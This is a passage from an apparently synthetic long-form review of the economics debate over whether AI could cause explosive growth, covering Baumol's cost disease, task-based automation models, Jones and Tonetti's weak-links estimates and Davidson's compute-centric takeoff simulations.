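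In *Comments from reviewer*, Gaggl agreed that AI had a positive probability of causing explosive growth, at least for a time. He compared research to fishing in a pond with a large but finite number of fish. AI might take over research completely while people were still needed to make things. If it kept finding ideas at a high, constant rate, growth could surely exceed 2%. He didn't know whether it would exceed 30%, but he saw no reason to rule it out.

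Gaggl was more doubtful about how long such growth could last, because people can only consume so much. He took $4 billion a year, roughly the increase in Bill Gates's wealth between 2017 and 2018, as a ceiling on what one person could consume. Average world income would rise from about $23,000 to that level in 46 years at 30% growth, compared with more than 600 years at 2%. Davidson replied that better technology could keep raising consumption even with fixed resources. Gaggl agreed, but pointed out that people who had enough of everything might want more variety, which might not appear as growth in output per person.

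Trammell and Korinek found a similar limit when they asked whether people might end the acceleration by ceasing to save as they grew rich. Under the usual assumptions about preferences, saving can't fall fast enough to do this. It can if people's willingness to postpone consumption falls far and fast enough as they get richer. People who already had nearly everything they could want might well behave that way, so Gaggl's doubt fits within the standard theory.

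Their survey covers many more models than either review. They ask what would follow in the long run if machines became good enough substitutes for people, but give no probabilities. The table shows their main results for growth.

| What AI automates | Further assumption | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Natural resources don't limit output, and technology for machines improves steadily | The growth rate keeps rising |
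| Production | Land keeps a fixed share of income | Faster, but steady |
| Research only | Ideas get harder to find quickly | Faster, but steady, if population grows |
| Research only | Ideas get harder to find slowly | Hyperbolic |
| Production and research | Semi-endogenous growth | Hyperbolic in nearly every case |

Growth in the case with land is steady but could still be explosive. If land receives 5% of income and capital the rest, output grows 20 times as fast as technology, compared with 1.5 times when capital's share is one third. Technology that improved by 1.5% a year would then support annual growth of 30% instead of 2.25%. Trammell and Korinek think resources could limit growth more strictly in the very long run but are unlikely to do so soon. Natural resources receive less than 5% of income, and people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight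 delivers it to the earth.

In most of these models, automating production also drives labour's share of income towards zero, but wages can rise or fall. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If the newcomers have the same skills as everyone else, wages return to their old level once there is enough equipment for the larger workforce. If their skills differ, total wages for existing workers rise. If land is scarce, wages can fall.

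That so many models agree is good evidence that the conditional claim is ordinary growth theory and not an oddity of Davidson's report. It is weaker evidence about the future, because all the models assume that machines can replace labour. Trammell and Korinek report that this wasn't yet true in 2025, when machines and workers were still complements. They also report that updating the economist William Nordhaus's tests for signs of an approaching growth explosion hadn't changed his negative result.

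### The knife-edge dispute

Davidson also argued that steady growth is harder to explain than it looks, because most theories of it depend on a coincidence. In Frankel's 1962 model, growth is steady only if doubling the capital behind each worker exactly doubles the worker's productivity. That doubling has to come from two separate effects combined, since workers have more equipment and also learn better methods by using it. The economist Robert Solow wrote that you would have to believe in the tooth fairy to expect such luck. Growiec proved in 2007 that a wide class of growth models can produce steady growth only if some exact condition holds.

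Davidson concluded that the steady growth of the last century might be a passing phase, which made both stagnation and explosive growth more plausible to him. This wasn't a core part of his case, and he accepted that some exact conditions are reasonable, such as constant returns to copying a factory and its staff.

Growth might also correct itself. In Oded Galor and David Weil's model from 2000, faster growth leads parents to have fewer children, and the smaller population then slows growth. In Pietro Peretto's model from 2020, new firms spread research over more products, which prevents runaway growth. Davidson suspected that Peretto's result still depended on an exact condition in the fixed cost each firm pays to produce. Peretto confirmed that growth would no longer be steady if he changed one exponent in the formula for that cost from 1 to 0.9.

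By Korinek's standard, an exact condition is acceptable if it is plausible and fits the evidence. Davidson's preferred explanation does well here because semi-endogenous models need population to grow at a constant rate, which it roughly did in the twentieth century. Davidson bases his expectation of slower growth on population forecasts, so it doesn't depend on the argument from coincidence.

That argument also matters less for a forecast to 2100 than for one about the distant future. Suppose that doubling the capital stock multiplied output by 2.07 instead of exactly 2. Growth would eventually explode, but a stock that started out growing at 2% a year would take more than a century to reach a growth rate of about 2.25%, by which time it would be eleven times as large, and another 80 years to reach about 2.5%. Nobody could distinguish this from steady growth in the twentieth-century data,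 and it wouldn't have dramatic effects by 2100.

Samuel Hammond turned the knife-edge argument against explosive growth in his Foundation for American Innovation essay *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), which responds to Davidson's report and a later review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He called explosive growth a trivial consequence of the AK model's exact conditions, where growth fades if returns to capital are even slightly below constant.

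This is correct if technology stands still, but growth can fade slowly. In the illustration, capital grows by 30% a year. If doubling capital multiplied output by 1.93 instead of 2, capital would still be growing by about 20% a year after it had grown a thousandfold.

If AI also does research, the result isn't a knife-edge, because it holds for every weight on accumulable inputs from a threshold upwards. Hammond himself reports that Erdil and Besiroglu found hyperbolic growth with a weight as low as 0.68. The threshold calculated above is higher, at 0.75, because the calculation includes land as an input to research too.

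Hammond's other objections are stronger. The figure of 0.68 relies on an estimate of what human research has achieved, and he expected the returns to fall towards zero as AI researchers multiplied, unless there was a major breakthrough. He compared AI workers to migrants in Qatar, whose labour adds little at the margin because employers can always hire more. Trammell and Korinek's comparison with immigration suggests that the value of extra workers depends on whether equipment keeps pace with the workforce, but more equipment won't help if the shortage is of good research questions.

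He also doubted that increasing returns in one business carry over to the whole economy. A pizzeria might use its profits to make pizza more efficiently, but customers will eventually want hamburgers instead, and new ideas about pizza don't necessarily help anyone make those. Peretto's model has a similar mechanism. Such a mechanism would weaken the ideas loop, although AI that could do all work could also do the research needed for other products.

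Finally, Hammond cited work by the economist Thomas Philippon in which technology improves by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. This would make percentage growth fade in today's economy, but not under full automation, because the growth rate 0.25A − 0.05 rises with A. But if A started at 0.33 and rose every year by 2% of that starting value, it would take about 160 years to reach 1.4, instead of the 73 it would take at 2% compound growth. Hammond himself forecast a temporary but possibly dramatic speed-up, and he struggled to imagine sustained 30% growth.

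The prediction of explosive growth depends on how much of the work people still do. If land has a weight of 0.1 and human tasks keep a combined weight of more than 0.15, the weight on accumulable inputs falls below 0.75. Growth then no longer accelerates, given Bloom and colleagues' estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find.

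## Tasks and goods that AI does not improve

The threshold of 0.75 assumes that the tasks people still do keep their current weight, however good AI becomes at the rest. Ben Jones and Vollrath expected that weight to grow. As AI made other things cheap, people would spend a growing share of their income on whatever it couldn't improve, and progress in those areas would increasingly determine how fast the whole economy grew. Jones thought this was the most important obstacle to explosive growth.

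### Baumol's cost disease

Economists call the mechanism Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. Suppose a shirt maker produces 100 shirts a day, and a day's pay for either a shirt maker or a nurse buys 100 shirts. New machines then let each shirt maker produce 1,000. If shirt makers' pay rises to match, hospitals have to pay nurses more or lose them to the factories. A day of nursing now costs as much as 1,000 shirts, although nurses work as they did before. People who still want nursing spend a larger share of their income on it, and further progress in making shirts adds less and less to total output.

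Agriculture has already become much more productive while shrinking as a share of the economy. Ben Jones cites an Illinois farmer who set a record in 2018 by harvesting 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single combine. Farming has fallen from about half of output in countries like the United States to a couple of percent. If a sector that size improved by 30% in a year, it would add only about 0.6 percentage points to overall growth.

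Computing has already had explosive growth. Under Moore's law, the long trend towards more transistors on each chip, the number of calculations that a dollar buys has risen by more than 30% a year. Yet American productivity growth, if anything, slowed down. Jones argues that this is because people still wanted electricity, transport, repairs and medical care, which improved little and so took up a larger share of spending.

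In Jones's travel example, a self-driving car replaces the driver, but a second car does not get the passenger there any sooner, and thousands more would cause traffic jams. Output would not rise much unless someone invented a faster way to travel. Jones thought the same was true of setting a bone or serving a good meal. In Davidson's argument, building more AI workers raises output, but more workers may not help with these services.

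Korinek and Ege Erdil, then a researcher at the AI think tank Epoch, gave Understanding AI a partial answer. Korinek expected much of the growth to come from better quality and new goods instead of larger quantities. Erdil pointed out that an airline can make flights far more comfortable even if it can't make them faster. The article notes that there may be a limit to comfort too.

Corn and computing are good evidence that very rapid progress in one area can leave overall growth unchanged. They are weaker evidence about AI that could do most kinds of work, because such AI, unlike a combine harvester, could also be used in other sectors, such as hospitals.

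### Growth as an average across products

Vollrath made the argument in terms of individual products. Overall productivity growth is an average of the growth in each product, weighted by how much people spend on it. In his example, productivity rises by 50% a year in product A and by 10% in product B. A becomes cheap relative to B, and if people want some of both, the share of spending that goes to A falls. Overall growth therefore falls towards 10%. If the rates were 100% and zero, overall growth would fall towards zero, and the faster A improved, the sooner this would happen.

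The table shows his first example under three illustrative assumptions: people start by spending equally on the two products, the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, and the economy's inputs don't change.

| Year | Share of spending on A | Overall growth | Output compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 1 |
| 5 | 32% | 23% | 3.0 times |
| 10 | 17% | 17% | 7.1 times |
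| 20 | 4% | 12% | 25 times |

Growth slows, as Vollrath said it would, but output still rises sevenfold in ten years, compared with 2.6-fold if both products had improved by only 10% a year. A bottleneck that eventually limits the growth rate can still allow a very large increase in output first.

Vollrath named three ways he might be wrong. First, AI might improve every product quickly. Growth would then tend towards the rate of the slowest-improving product, which could still be high, such as 20%. He found it unbelievable that AI would improve everything equally, but fast growth would require only that no important product lag far behind. Second, people might treat products as substitutes and buy ever more of whatever became cheaper. He doubted this because manufacturing's share of output has fallen even as factories have become far more productive. When refrigerators become cheap, people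 buy one and spend the rest of their money on holidays, surgery or classes. Third, AI might invent new kinds of product, and spending on them could keep growth high for a while.

Davidson replied that most of the world is far from having enough. Average world income was about a sixth of the American average, so catching up would multiply GWP by about six. Vollrath called this a good counterargument but added that at 30% growth everyone would soon be rich enough for his point to apply. At that rate, a sixfold rise would take about seven years. Davidson made a similar case to Ben Jones, who thought it changed the subject because models of AI and growth concern the most advanced economies. Jones argued that poor countries lag behind for reasons such as corruption and weak property rights, which AI might not fix.

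Davidson also pointed to people whose incomes are up to 1,000 times the American average. If everyone could live like them, output could rise a long way. Vollrath replied that Jeff Bezos was about 60,000 times as wealthy as Vollrath himself but certainly didn't own 60,000 times as many refrigerators. Most of Bezos's income goes back into investments, and much of the rest probably buys things that take a lot of labour, such as a suit made from hand-spun yarn. Vollrath expected other people to develop similar tastes as they grew richer, and sellers to advertise how inefficiently they made their goods.

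He conceded more about goods that people never have enough of. Rival countries might spend more on weapons as weapons became cheaper. People always want better health, so they might keep building robots to do medical research long after they had enough robot butlers. He was sure productivity would level off eventually, but he thought it might do so decades or centuries from now, at 100 or 1,000 times today's level.

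This is hard to reconcile with the probabilities he gave earlier. He put the chance of explosive growth at about zero for GWP and perhaps 20% for productivity, assuming AI that could replace people in every task. A hundredfold rise at 30% a year takes nearly 18 years, so a ceiling that high would allow a long spell of explosive growth. His near-zero figure depends at least as much on another expectation, that people would respond to higher productivity by working and investing less.

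### A model of tasks

Philippe Aghion, Ben Jones and Chad Jones gave the argument a formal version in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They treated production as a large number of tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. In a simple case, where each machine or worker produces one unit, output is

Y = [β × (K/β)^ρ + (1−β) × (L/(1−β))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, and β is the share of tasks that machines do. K/β is the number of machines per automated task, and L/(1−β) is the number of workers per remaining task. Economists call this a constant-elasticity formula because the elasticity of substitution between tasks is always 1/(1−ρ). A negative ρ makes this elasticity less than 1, so the tasks are complements.

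Suppose ρ is −1, which gives an elasticity of 0.5. As the number of machines grows without limit, the first term shrinks to zero because its exponent is negative, and output approaches L/(1−β)². Output therefore has a ceiling as long as people do any task, but the ceiling rises steeply as automation spreads. With half of all tasks automated, output can never exceed four times what the workers would produce with no automation. With 90% automated, the ceiling is 100 times what they would produce, and with 99%, it is 10,000 times.

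In this model, new automation spreads the machines over more tasks and concentrates the workers on fewer. If machines take over 2% of the remaining human tasks every year, the ceiling rises by about 4% a year, in the first year of automation as in the hundredth. Automation at a steady pace therefore produces steady growth, which may explain how automation could continue for 150 years while American income per person grew at a constant 2% a year.

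Growth can explode if machines eventually do everything, because the second term then disappears and output depends only on machines. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, summarise the earlier paper as showing that bottlenecks may limit the effect of automation on growth, but that an explosion is possible if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. The earlier paper, which sceptics cite for bottlenecks, therefore also contains the result that Davidson relies on.

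Vollrath applied the same logic to the goods people buy, whereas the paper applies it to the tasks involved in making them. *GATE* (2025), Epoch's simulation of AI automation, treats work tasks as complements, with a single constant parameter, but leaves out complementarity between goods that are easy and hard to automate. Epoch acknowledges in the documentation that adding this could strengthen Baumol's effect.

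### When AI does half of all tasks

Ben Jones wrote to Davidson that, with the usual value for the bottleneck parameter, income per person would rise by only 50% if AI could do half of the tasks in the economy with infinite productivity. Davidson calculated that output would rise fourfold, using ρ = −0.5, an elasticity of substitution of two thirds, which he understood to be standard. Neither showed his calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct.

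Put half of the tasks in each of two groups with equal weight, so that

Y = [½ × X₁^ρ + ½ × X₂^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where X₁ and X₂ are the amounts of each group. Both start at 1, which makes Y equal to 1. If AI makes X₂ infinite and ρ is negative, the second term is zero and Y becomes (½)^(1/ρ), which equals 2^(1/|ρ|). With ρ = −0.5, this is 2², or 4. For a rise of only 50%, ρ has to be about −1.71, which means an elasticity of about 0.37. The two answers are consistent with the same formula and differ only in the elasticity.

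Both answers also assume that the workers AI replaces do nothing afterwards. If they moved to the remaining tasks and did them as well as the workers already there, X₁ would double, and so would output. Jones's 50% rise would become a threefold increase, and Davidson's fourfold increase would become an eightfold one. The table extends the calculation to other elasticities. Its last column shows how many years of 30% growth would add up to the gain.

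| Elasticity between tasks | Output if replaced workers stay idle | Output if they move to the remaining tasks | Years of 30% growth in the larger figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 times | 2.4 times | 3.3 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 2.7 times | 3.8 |
| 0.37 | 1.5 times | 3 times | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times | 5.3 |
| 0.67 | 4 times | 8 times | 7.9 |

These increases would happen only once, and growth would then return to the pace of the tasks people still do. For growth to be explosive, even in the most favourable row, AI would have to take over half of all work in less than eight years. Some workers would be worse at their new tasks, so the true gain should lie between the figures in the middle columns.

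The movement of workers between tasks matters more as AI does more of them. If AI did 95% of tasks and the elasticity were 0.3, output would rise 3.6 times if the replaced workers stayed idle. If everyone worked on the remaining 5%, it would rise about 72 times, enough for 16 years of growth at 30%. Bottlenecks would have only a modest effect on growth during those years, but would determine it entirely afterward.

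Davidson had argued that AI could bring very large gains before Baumol's effect took hold. He wrote that top-quality thinking is scarce, and that once one AI system became a world-class expert in medicine or law, people could run as many copies as they liked. AI could also guide workers in factories and workshops from moment to moment. Jones didn't see why there would be a delay, since prices fall as soon as quantities rise. Jones was right about the timing, but the formula already allows for falling prices, so Davidson's fourfold gain doesn't depend on a delay.

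Davidson also replied to Jones that AI could take up other work once people had enough of its existing services. It might research ways to extend life, which people would pay a great deal for, or design robots and direct them on building sites. In the task model, β would then keep rising. Jones had already said that growth might change if AI could automate everything, so by then they disagreed mainly about how much of the economy AI would reach, and how soon.

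### Weak links and the evidence on the elasticity

Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti, both at Stanford, have since tried to measure these quantities. They call the remaining tasks weak links, an idea they trace to another of Michael Kremer's 1993 papers, *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*. The theory is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, although the shuttle's other parts worked.

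Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. Nobody has measured this number directly, so they infer it from estimates of how easily firms replace labour with capital. Sebastian Gechert and colleagues (2022) reviewed many of these estimates and argue for an average of 0.3. Alwyn Young (2025) finds 0.4 to 0.5, and Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval (2021) find 0.5 to 0.7.

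Jones and Tonetti argue that these estimates should all be higher than the elasticity between tasks. When machines become cheaper, firms use more of them for tasks machines already do and also give them some new tasks. The estimates combine both responses, but only the first belongs in the formula. Davidson's two thirds is near the top of even these higher estimates, so the 0.37 implied by Ben Jones's answer is easier to defend.

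They also note that the share of American business income going to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although chips have tens of millions of times more transistors than in the 1970s. If the elasticity were above 1, the share should have kept rising as computing got cheaper. Its rise in the 1990s suggests that for some years firms found new uses for computers faster than prices fell.

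None of this evidence comes from changes as large as the ones in the formula. Economists estimate elasticities from ordinary differences in wages and prices, and these estimates may not hold when the cost of half of all work falls to zero. The data also come from a time when no machine could do most of what people do.

With an elasticity of 0.3, the effects of even perfect AI can look small. Software accounts for about 2% of American output, and making it infinitely productive would add less than 1% to total output. Jones and Tonetti find that output would rise by only 18% if AI became infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy. The gain would be 50% with an elasticity of 0.5, and output would more than triple with an elasticity of 0.75.

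The replaced workers stay idle in this calculation too. If they moved to the remaining human tasks and were as good at them as the people already there, the gain at an elasticity of 0.3 would be about 48%, which is still far from explosive. Understanding AI spoke to people on both sides and came to a similar view, that automating every job people can do remotely probably wouldn't cause explosive growth by itself, because most jobs involve physical work. Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who take explosive growth seriously, also list physical bottlenecks among the open questions in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023).

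### Past automation and two possible futures

Jones and Tonetti also asked how much automation has contributed to growth. To find out which tasks machines had taken over and when, they had ChatGPT's research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one in each decade. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. In a typical year, machines took over 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

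From this they infer that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had automated nothing new after 1950 while existing machines kept improving, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. Weak links soon limit the gains from improving machines on a fixed set of tasks, so most of the benefit came from using machines for more tasks.

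The result depends heavily on ChatGPT's answers, a measurement the paper calls heroic. If the true rate of automation were half the measured rate, the minimum gap between machines and people would shrink from 3.6 points to 0.1. Changing the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.1 matters less, since the lost share of productivity growth is still at least 57%.

They simulate a future economy that spends part of its output on research. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. Ideas get harder to find at about the rate that Bloom and colleagues estimated. They run two versions, in which machines throughout the economy improve either at the past rate for private business as a whole or at the past rate for the computer industry. The results below come from the March 2026 draft, which is labeled preliminary.

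| | Like private business so far | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth in income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | Nearly 10% by 2040 |
| If the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero | Growth approaches 19% a year, very slowly | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
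| If 3% of tasks always need people | Growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year | Growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year |

In the slower version, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would have been at constant growth. The results also look the same for 75 years whether machines will eventually do every task or 3% of tasks will always need people. Even a permanent bottleneck might therefore not show up in the data this century.

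The eventual growth rate of 19% is quite uncertain because it depends heavily on Φ, which measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. The formula is Φn/(1−Φ), where n is population growth of 1% a year. Jones and Tonetti estimate Φ at 0.95. If it were 0.90, the eventual rate would be 9%, and if it were 0.98, 49%. At 1 or above, growth explodes. The data aren't good enough to estimate Φ that precisely, so their slower version isn't strong evidence that growth will stay below 30% in the long run.

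In the faster version, Φ is 2.06. Replacing b with Φ−1 in the formula for Roodman's curve, 1/(b × g), gives about 23 years with initial growth of 4.2%. The full simulation takes about 40 years, and the paper attributes the delay to weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, slides for a talk in May, Chad Jones (2026) showed revised figures in which growth in this version reaches 13%. He concluded that growth could explode, but slowly.

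An explosion before 2060 is slow only compared with forecasts of one within a few years. For income to become infinite by then, its growth must first exceed Davidson's threshold of 30% a year. Jones and Tonetti describe their two versions as extremes and expect something in between. But anyone who gave the faster version even a modest chance, and thought that machines would eventually do everything essential, would be close to Davidson's lower bound of 10% for the probability of explosive growth by 2100.

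The disagreement can look larger than it is because people have different periods in mind. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) contrasts the large effects some AI researchers expect within decades or even years with the small gains Jones and Tonetti find by 2040, and attributes most of the gap to weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws a similar lesson from an essay by Chad Jones in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. Modest effects for a decade or two are compatible with explosive growth later in the century, the period Davidson's estimate covers.

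### How quickly the remaining tasks could go

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), written after the blogger heard Chad Jones speak, objects more to the assumed pace of automation than to the elasticity. It argues that once machines can do all the essential tasks, it no longer matters how badly the economy would cope with a shortage of human labour. The post predicts robots that can do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and growth of at least 30% by 2040.

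The task model supports the first part of this. If machines are already so plentiful that only human tasks limit output, an elasticity of 0.3 and automation of 1.7% of those tasks each year give output growth of about 2.5% a year. Raising the elasticity to Davidson's two thirds increases growth to about 5%. To reach 30% growth at an elasticity of 0.3, machines would have to take over about a sixth of the remaining human tasks every year, ten times the pace that Jones and Tonetti measured. At an elasticity of two thirds, they would have to take over about a twelfth. Within the range economists debate, the elasticity therefore affects growth less than the speed of automation does.

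The case for such speed is weaker. Bayesian Investor relies on AI's rapid progress on tests of cognitive work and assumes that physical work will follow, with ordinary hardware engineering as the main obstacle. Chad Jones's examples of tasks that may need people for decades include calming a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. He notes in his slides that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA's 2005 race for driverless vehicles.

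Automation might also speed up where it is lagging. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Bryant Xia model machines that improve with the data they gather in use. When tasks are complements, the worst-performing machines produce the scarcest and most valuable output, so firms invest more capital in those tasks and collect more data. In the model, automation then spreads fast enough to outweigh Baumol's effect. This investment can remove a bottleneck only if a lack of data is what holds the machines back, which seems more likely for driving than for childcare.

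Ben Jones told Understanding AI that robots able to match people physically and mentally could bring very rapid growth. Korinek raised a harder case, in which people want some goods, such as human company, only from other people. Many customers still pay for a barista, for example, even though machines already make excellent coffee. If goods like these count as essential, better robots won't remove the bottleneck. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year if such tasks permanently make up 3% of all tasks.

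## Simulating AI takeoff from computing power

Jones and Tonetti based their pace of automation on the past, when machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks in a typical year. In his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson tried to calculate the future pace from the growth of computing power. In his median result, AI takes about three years to go from being able to automate a fifth of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them.

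Davidson's cognitive tasks include everything a person's brain does at work. They cover a plumber's decision about how to fix a leak, for example, but not the physical repair. He weighted each task by what people earned from it in 2020. He counted AI as able to automate a task if organisations that made it a priority could profitably automate the task within a year, and if there were enough computers to replace everyone doing it.

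Workers receive about half of the world's annual output of $100 trillion, so a fifth of their work is worth roughly $10 trillion a year. Davidson measured takeoff from the point where AI could do that fifth because a single success, such as driverless vehicles, might account for 5% of work, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy.

### One pass through the model

Developers train an AI system by running a very large number of arithmetic operations on computer chips. Better algorithms reach the same result with fewer operations. Effective compute combines the two by counting operations at their 2020 value, so if algorithms become ten times as efficient, each operation counts as ten. For the largest training run,

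effective compute = dollars spent × operations per dollar × efficiency of algorithms

For example, a $100 million run at 10^17 operations per dollar, with algorithms twice as efficient as in 2020, has an effective compute of 2 × 10^25. The simulation repeats five steps in every period:

1. Multiply the three quantities to get the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. Convert it into the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do. In Davidson's best guess, 10^32 operations are enough for 20% of tasks and 10^36 for all of them.
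3. Check that there are enough chips to run AI on those tasks, and move people to the tasks that remain.
4. Calculate output and research progress, using the constant-elasticity formula for tasks.
5. Increase spending as output grows, improve chips and algorithms according to the research done, and start again.

Automation has a large effect even when AI does only some of the work. With Davidson's elasticity of two thirds, output can rise up to eightfold when AI does half of all tasks. When AI does three quarters of tasks, output rises at least fourfold, because people concentrate on the remaining quarter, and up to 64-fold if AI is unlimited. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, the 64-fold limit falls to about sevenfold. The formula also applies to research, so a lower elasticity weakens the feedback from AI to better chips and algorithms.

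Davidson reserved some tasks for machinery and equipment, which neither people nor AI can replace. He estimated that unlimited AI without any extra equipment would raise world output about sixfold and progress in hardware research about a hundredfold. He called these estimates wild guesses. The full *Takeoff speeds report* gives a figure of about fourfold for output.

Davidson set investment in the model by rules of thumb. Spending follows recent trends until AI can automate about 6% of tasks, when the world "wakes up" to AI's value. Inputs to hardware research then grow by 17% a year instead of 4%, and developers quickly devote a larger share of the world's AI chips to the biggest training run. He based these rates on the semiconductor industry, wartime munitions production, and American defence and space research after the Second World War.

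### From eight years to three

The length of takeoff is roughly the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do them all, divided by the rate at which effective compute grows. Davidson put the gap at a factor of 10,000, or four factors of ten. He estimated that human investment alone would cover about half a factor of ten a year, which gives eight years. The table shows how the estimate changed as he added detail.

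| Calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Gap divided by speed, with human investment only | 8 |
| Simulation with a more careful account of human investment | 12 |
| The same simulation, with AI speeding up research and output | 5 |
| Median of many simulations, in which the gap is usually smaller | 4 |
| The same, if AI research may be easier to automate than other work | 3 |

The feedback from AI accounts for most of the reduction, from twelve years to five. The remaining two-year reduction comes from how Davidson handled uncertainty. He ran 10,000 simulations, drawing each input at random between a cautious and an aggressive value. He redrew most of the inputs whenever they implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This ruled out many of the wider gaps and reduced the median gap from 10,000-fold to about 2,000-fold.

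He also ran the simulations with a lower median estimate of the computing power needed for full automation, about 10^31 operations instead of 10^36.

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate: years from 20% to 100% | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Main estimate: date of full cognitive automation | 2029 | 2043 | 2100 or later |
| Lower requirement: years from 20% to 100% | 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.1 |
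| Lower requirement: date of full cognitive automation | 2027 | 2033 | 2054 |

Five years before full cognitive automation, the median doubling time of world output in these simulations is 8.4 years. Two years before, it has fallen to 2.4 years, which means growth of about 33% a year, so explosive growth begins before AI can do every cognitive task. Davidson warned that these growth rates are too high, because the simulation lets people use AI as soon as it exists.

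His personal estimate had the same median but a wider range. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year, mainly because AI might improve in a sudden jump. He also generally expected takeoff to last about 30% longer than in the simulations, because developers have to gather data and displaced workers need time to move.

### The inputs that matter most

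Davidson varied each input from its cautious to its aggressive value while holding the others fixed. The effective compute needed for full automation mattered most, followed by the gap in effective compute between automating 20% and 100% of tasks. The next three inputs were how well research can be divided among more researchers, how much progress research on algorithms yields, and how much easier AI research is to automate than other work. The strength of bottlenecks in research ranked sixth.

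If full automation needs less computing power, it comes sooner and the last stretch is faster. A lower requirement limits how wide the gap can be. It also means that the largest training run will still use a small share of the world's chips when AI reaches 20%, so developers can speed up by taking a larger share. Davidson thought this alone could cover a factor of ten in effective compute, which is half the distance on a log scale if the gap is only 100-fold.

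If the requirement for full automation stays at 10^36, widening the gap makes takeoff last longer but brings full automation sooner. A gap of four factors of ten puts the 20% mark at 10^32, while a gap of six puts it at 10^30. With the wider gap, useful AI arrives earlier and has more time to speed up research.

The evidence for both inputs is thin. Davidson took the requirement from Cotra's forecast, which relies on comparisons with the human brain. He based the gap partly on the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose training runs differed in computing power by a factor of about 300. He guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough, which suggests a gap of five orders of magnitude. Evidence on human brain size and IQ suggests only one or two. He settled on four and thought anything from one to eight was plausible.

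Ben Jones was concerned with how much output rises when AI does some tasks and people do the rest. Davidson's low ranking of bottlenecks doesn't address that concern, because it is about when AI could do the tasks. A severe bottleneck could hold down output for years but have much less effect on that date.

### Borrowed economics and assumptions about AI

Much of the model is ordinary growth economics, and an economist would recognise the equations even if they might dispute the numbers. Research follows semi-endogenous equations, in which progress gets harder, and automation follows task models like the one by Aghion, Ben Jones and Chad Jones. Extra output also pays for more capital, as in standard growth models.

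The rest of the model depends on claims about AI that economists cannot test with growth theory. Davidson assumed that, with 2020 algorithms, some amount of computing power would have been enough to train AI to do every cognitive task, and that later algorithms only reduce that amount. He also assumed that AI's abilities improve smoothly as effective compute grows, and he left out the supply of training data. If progress requires a new kind of algorithm, more computing power might not produce it.

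Davidson didn't use economists' standard methods for modelling investment. No firm in the simulation weighs the cost of a training run against its expected profit. Davidson, who now works at Forethought, has called this a significant weakness of the report.

### Who reviewed the 2023 report

Growth economists do not appear to have publicly reviewed this report as they did the 2021 one. Davidson thanked Korinek and Growiec for feedback, but neither seems to have published comments on it. Ben Jones, Vollrath, Gaggl, Chad Jones and Trammell are not in the acknowledgements, which mostly list people who work on AI and its risks. Garfinkel hosted a presentation of the draft at the Centre for the Governance of AI, according to GovAI's *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023).

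The most detailed published review, *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, is unsigned. The reviewer follows machine learning research very closely and gives no sign of being an economist. The reviewer compared Davidson's project to someone in 1750 trying to forecast the industrial revolution without knowing about electricity, aircraft, computers or nuclear weapons. The reviewer thought the report was close to the best this kind of analysis could achieve, and useful as a baseline, but warned that the forms of the equations could be completely wrong.

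One such form is the multiplication of computing power by algorithmic efficiency. The reviewer cited a 2021 comparison by Droppo and Elibol of two designs for acoustic models, which process recorded speech: the older LSTM and the transformer, which is also used for language models. The transformer's advantage grew in proportion to the size of the training run raised to the power of 0.18. From 10^24 operations to 10^36, the advantage would grow by a factor of (10^12)^0.18, or about 150. Davidson's formula would not capture this growth because it gives each improvement in algorithms the same value at every scale.

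The reviewer also thought Davidson had misread some of the evidence on the gap. The computing power needed to take an AI from beginner to champion at the game of Go is weak evidence of the gap between the easiest and hardest jobs in the economy. Several of the other comparisons give only a minimum for the gap. Davidson averaged them, but if one shows that the gap is at least a factor of 100 and another that it is at least 10,000, then the gap is at least 10,000. This seems right, and a larger gap would mean a slower takeoff than Davidson estimated.

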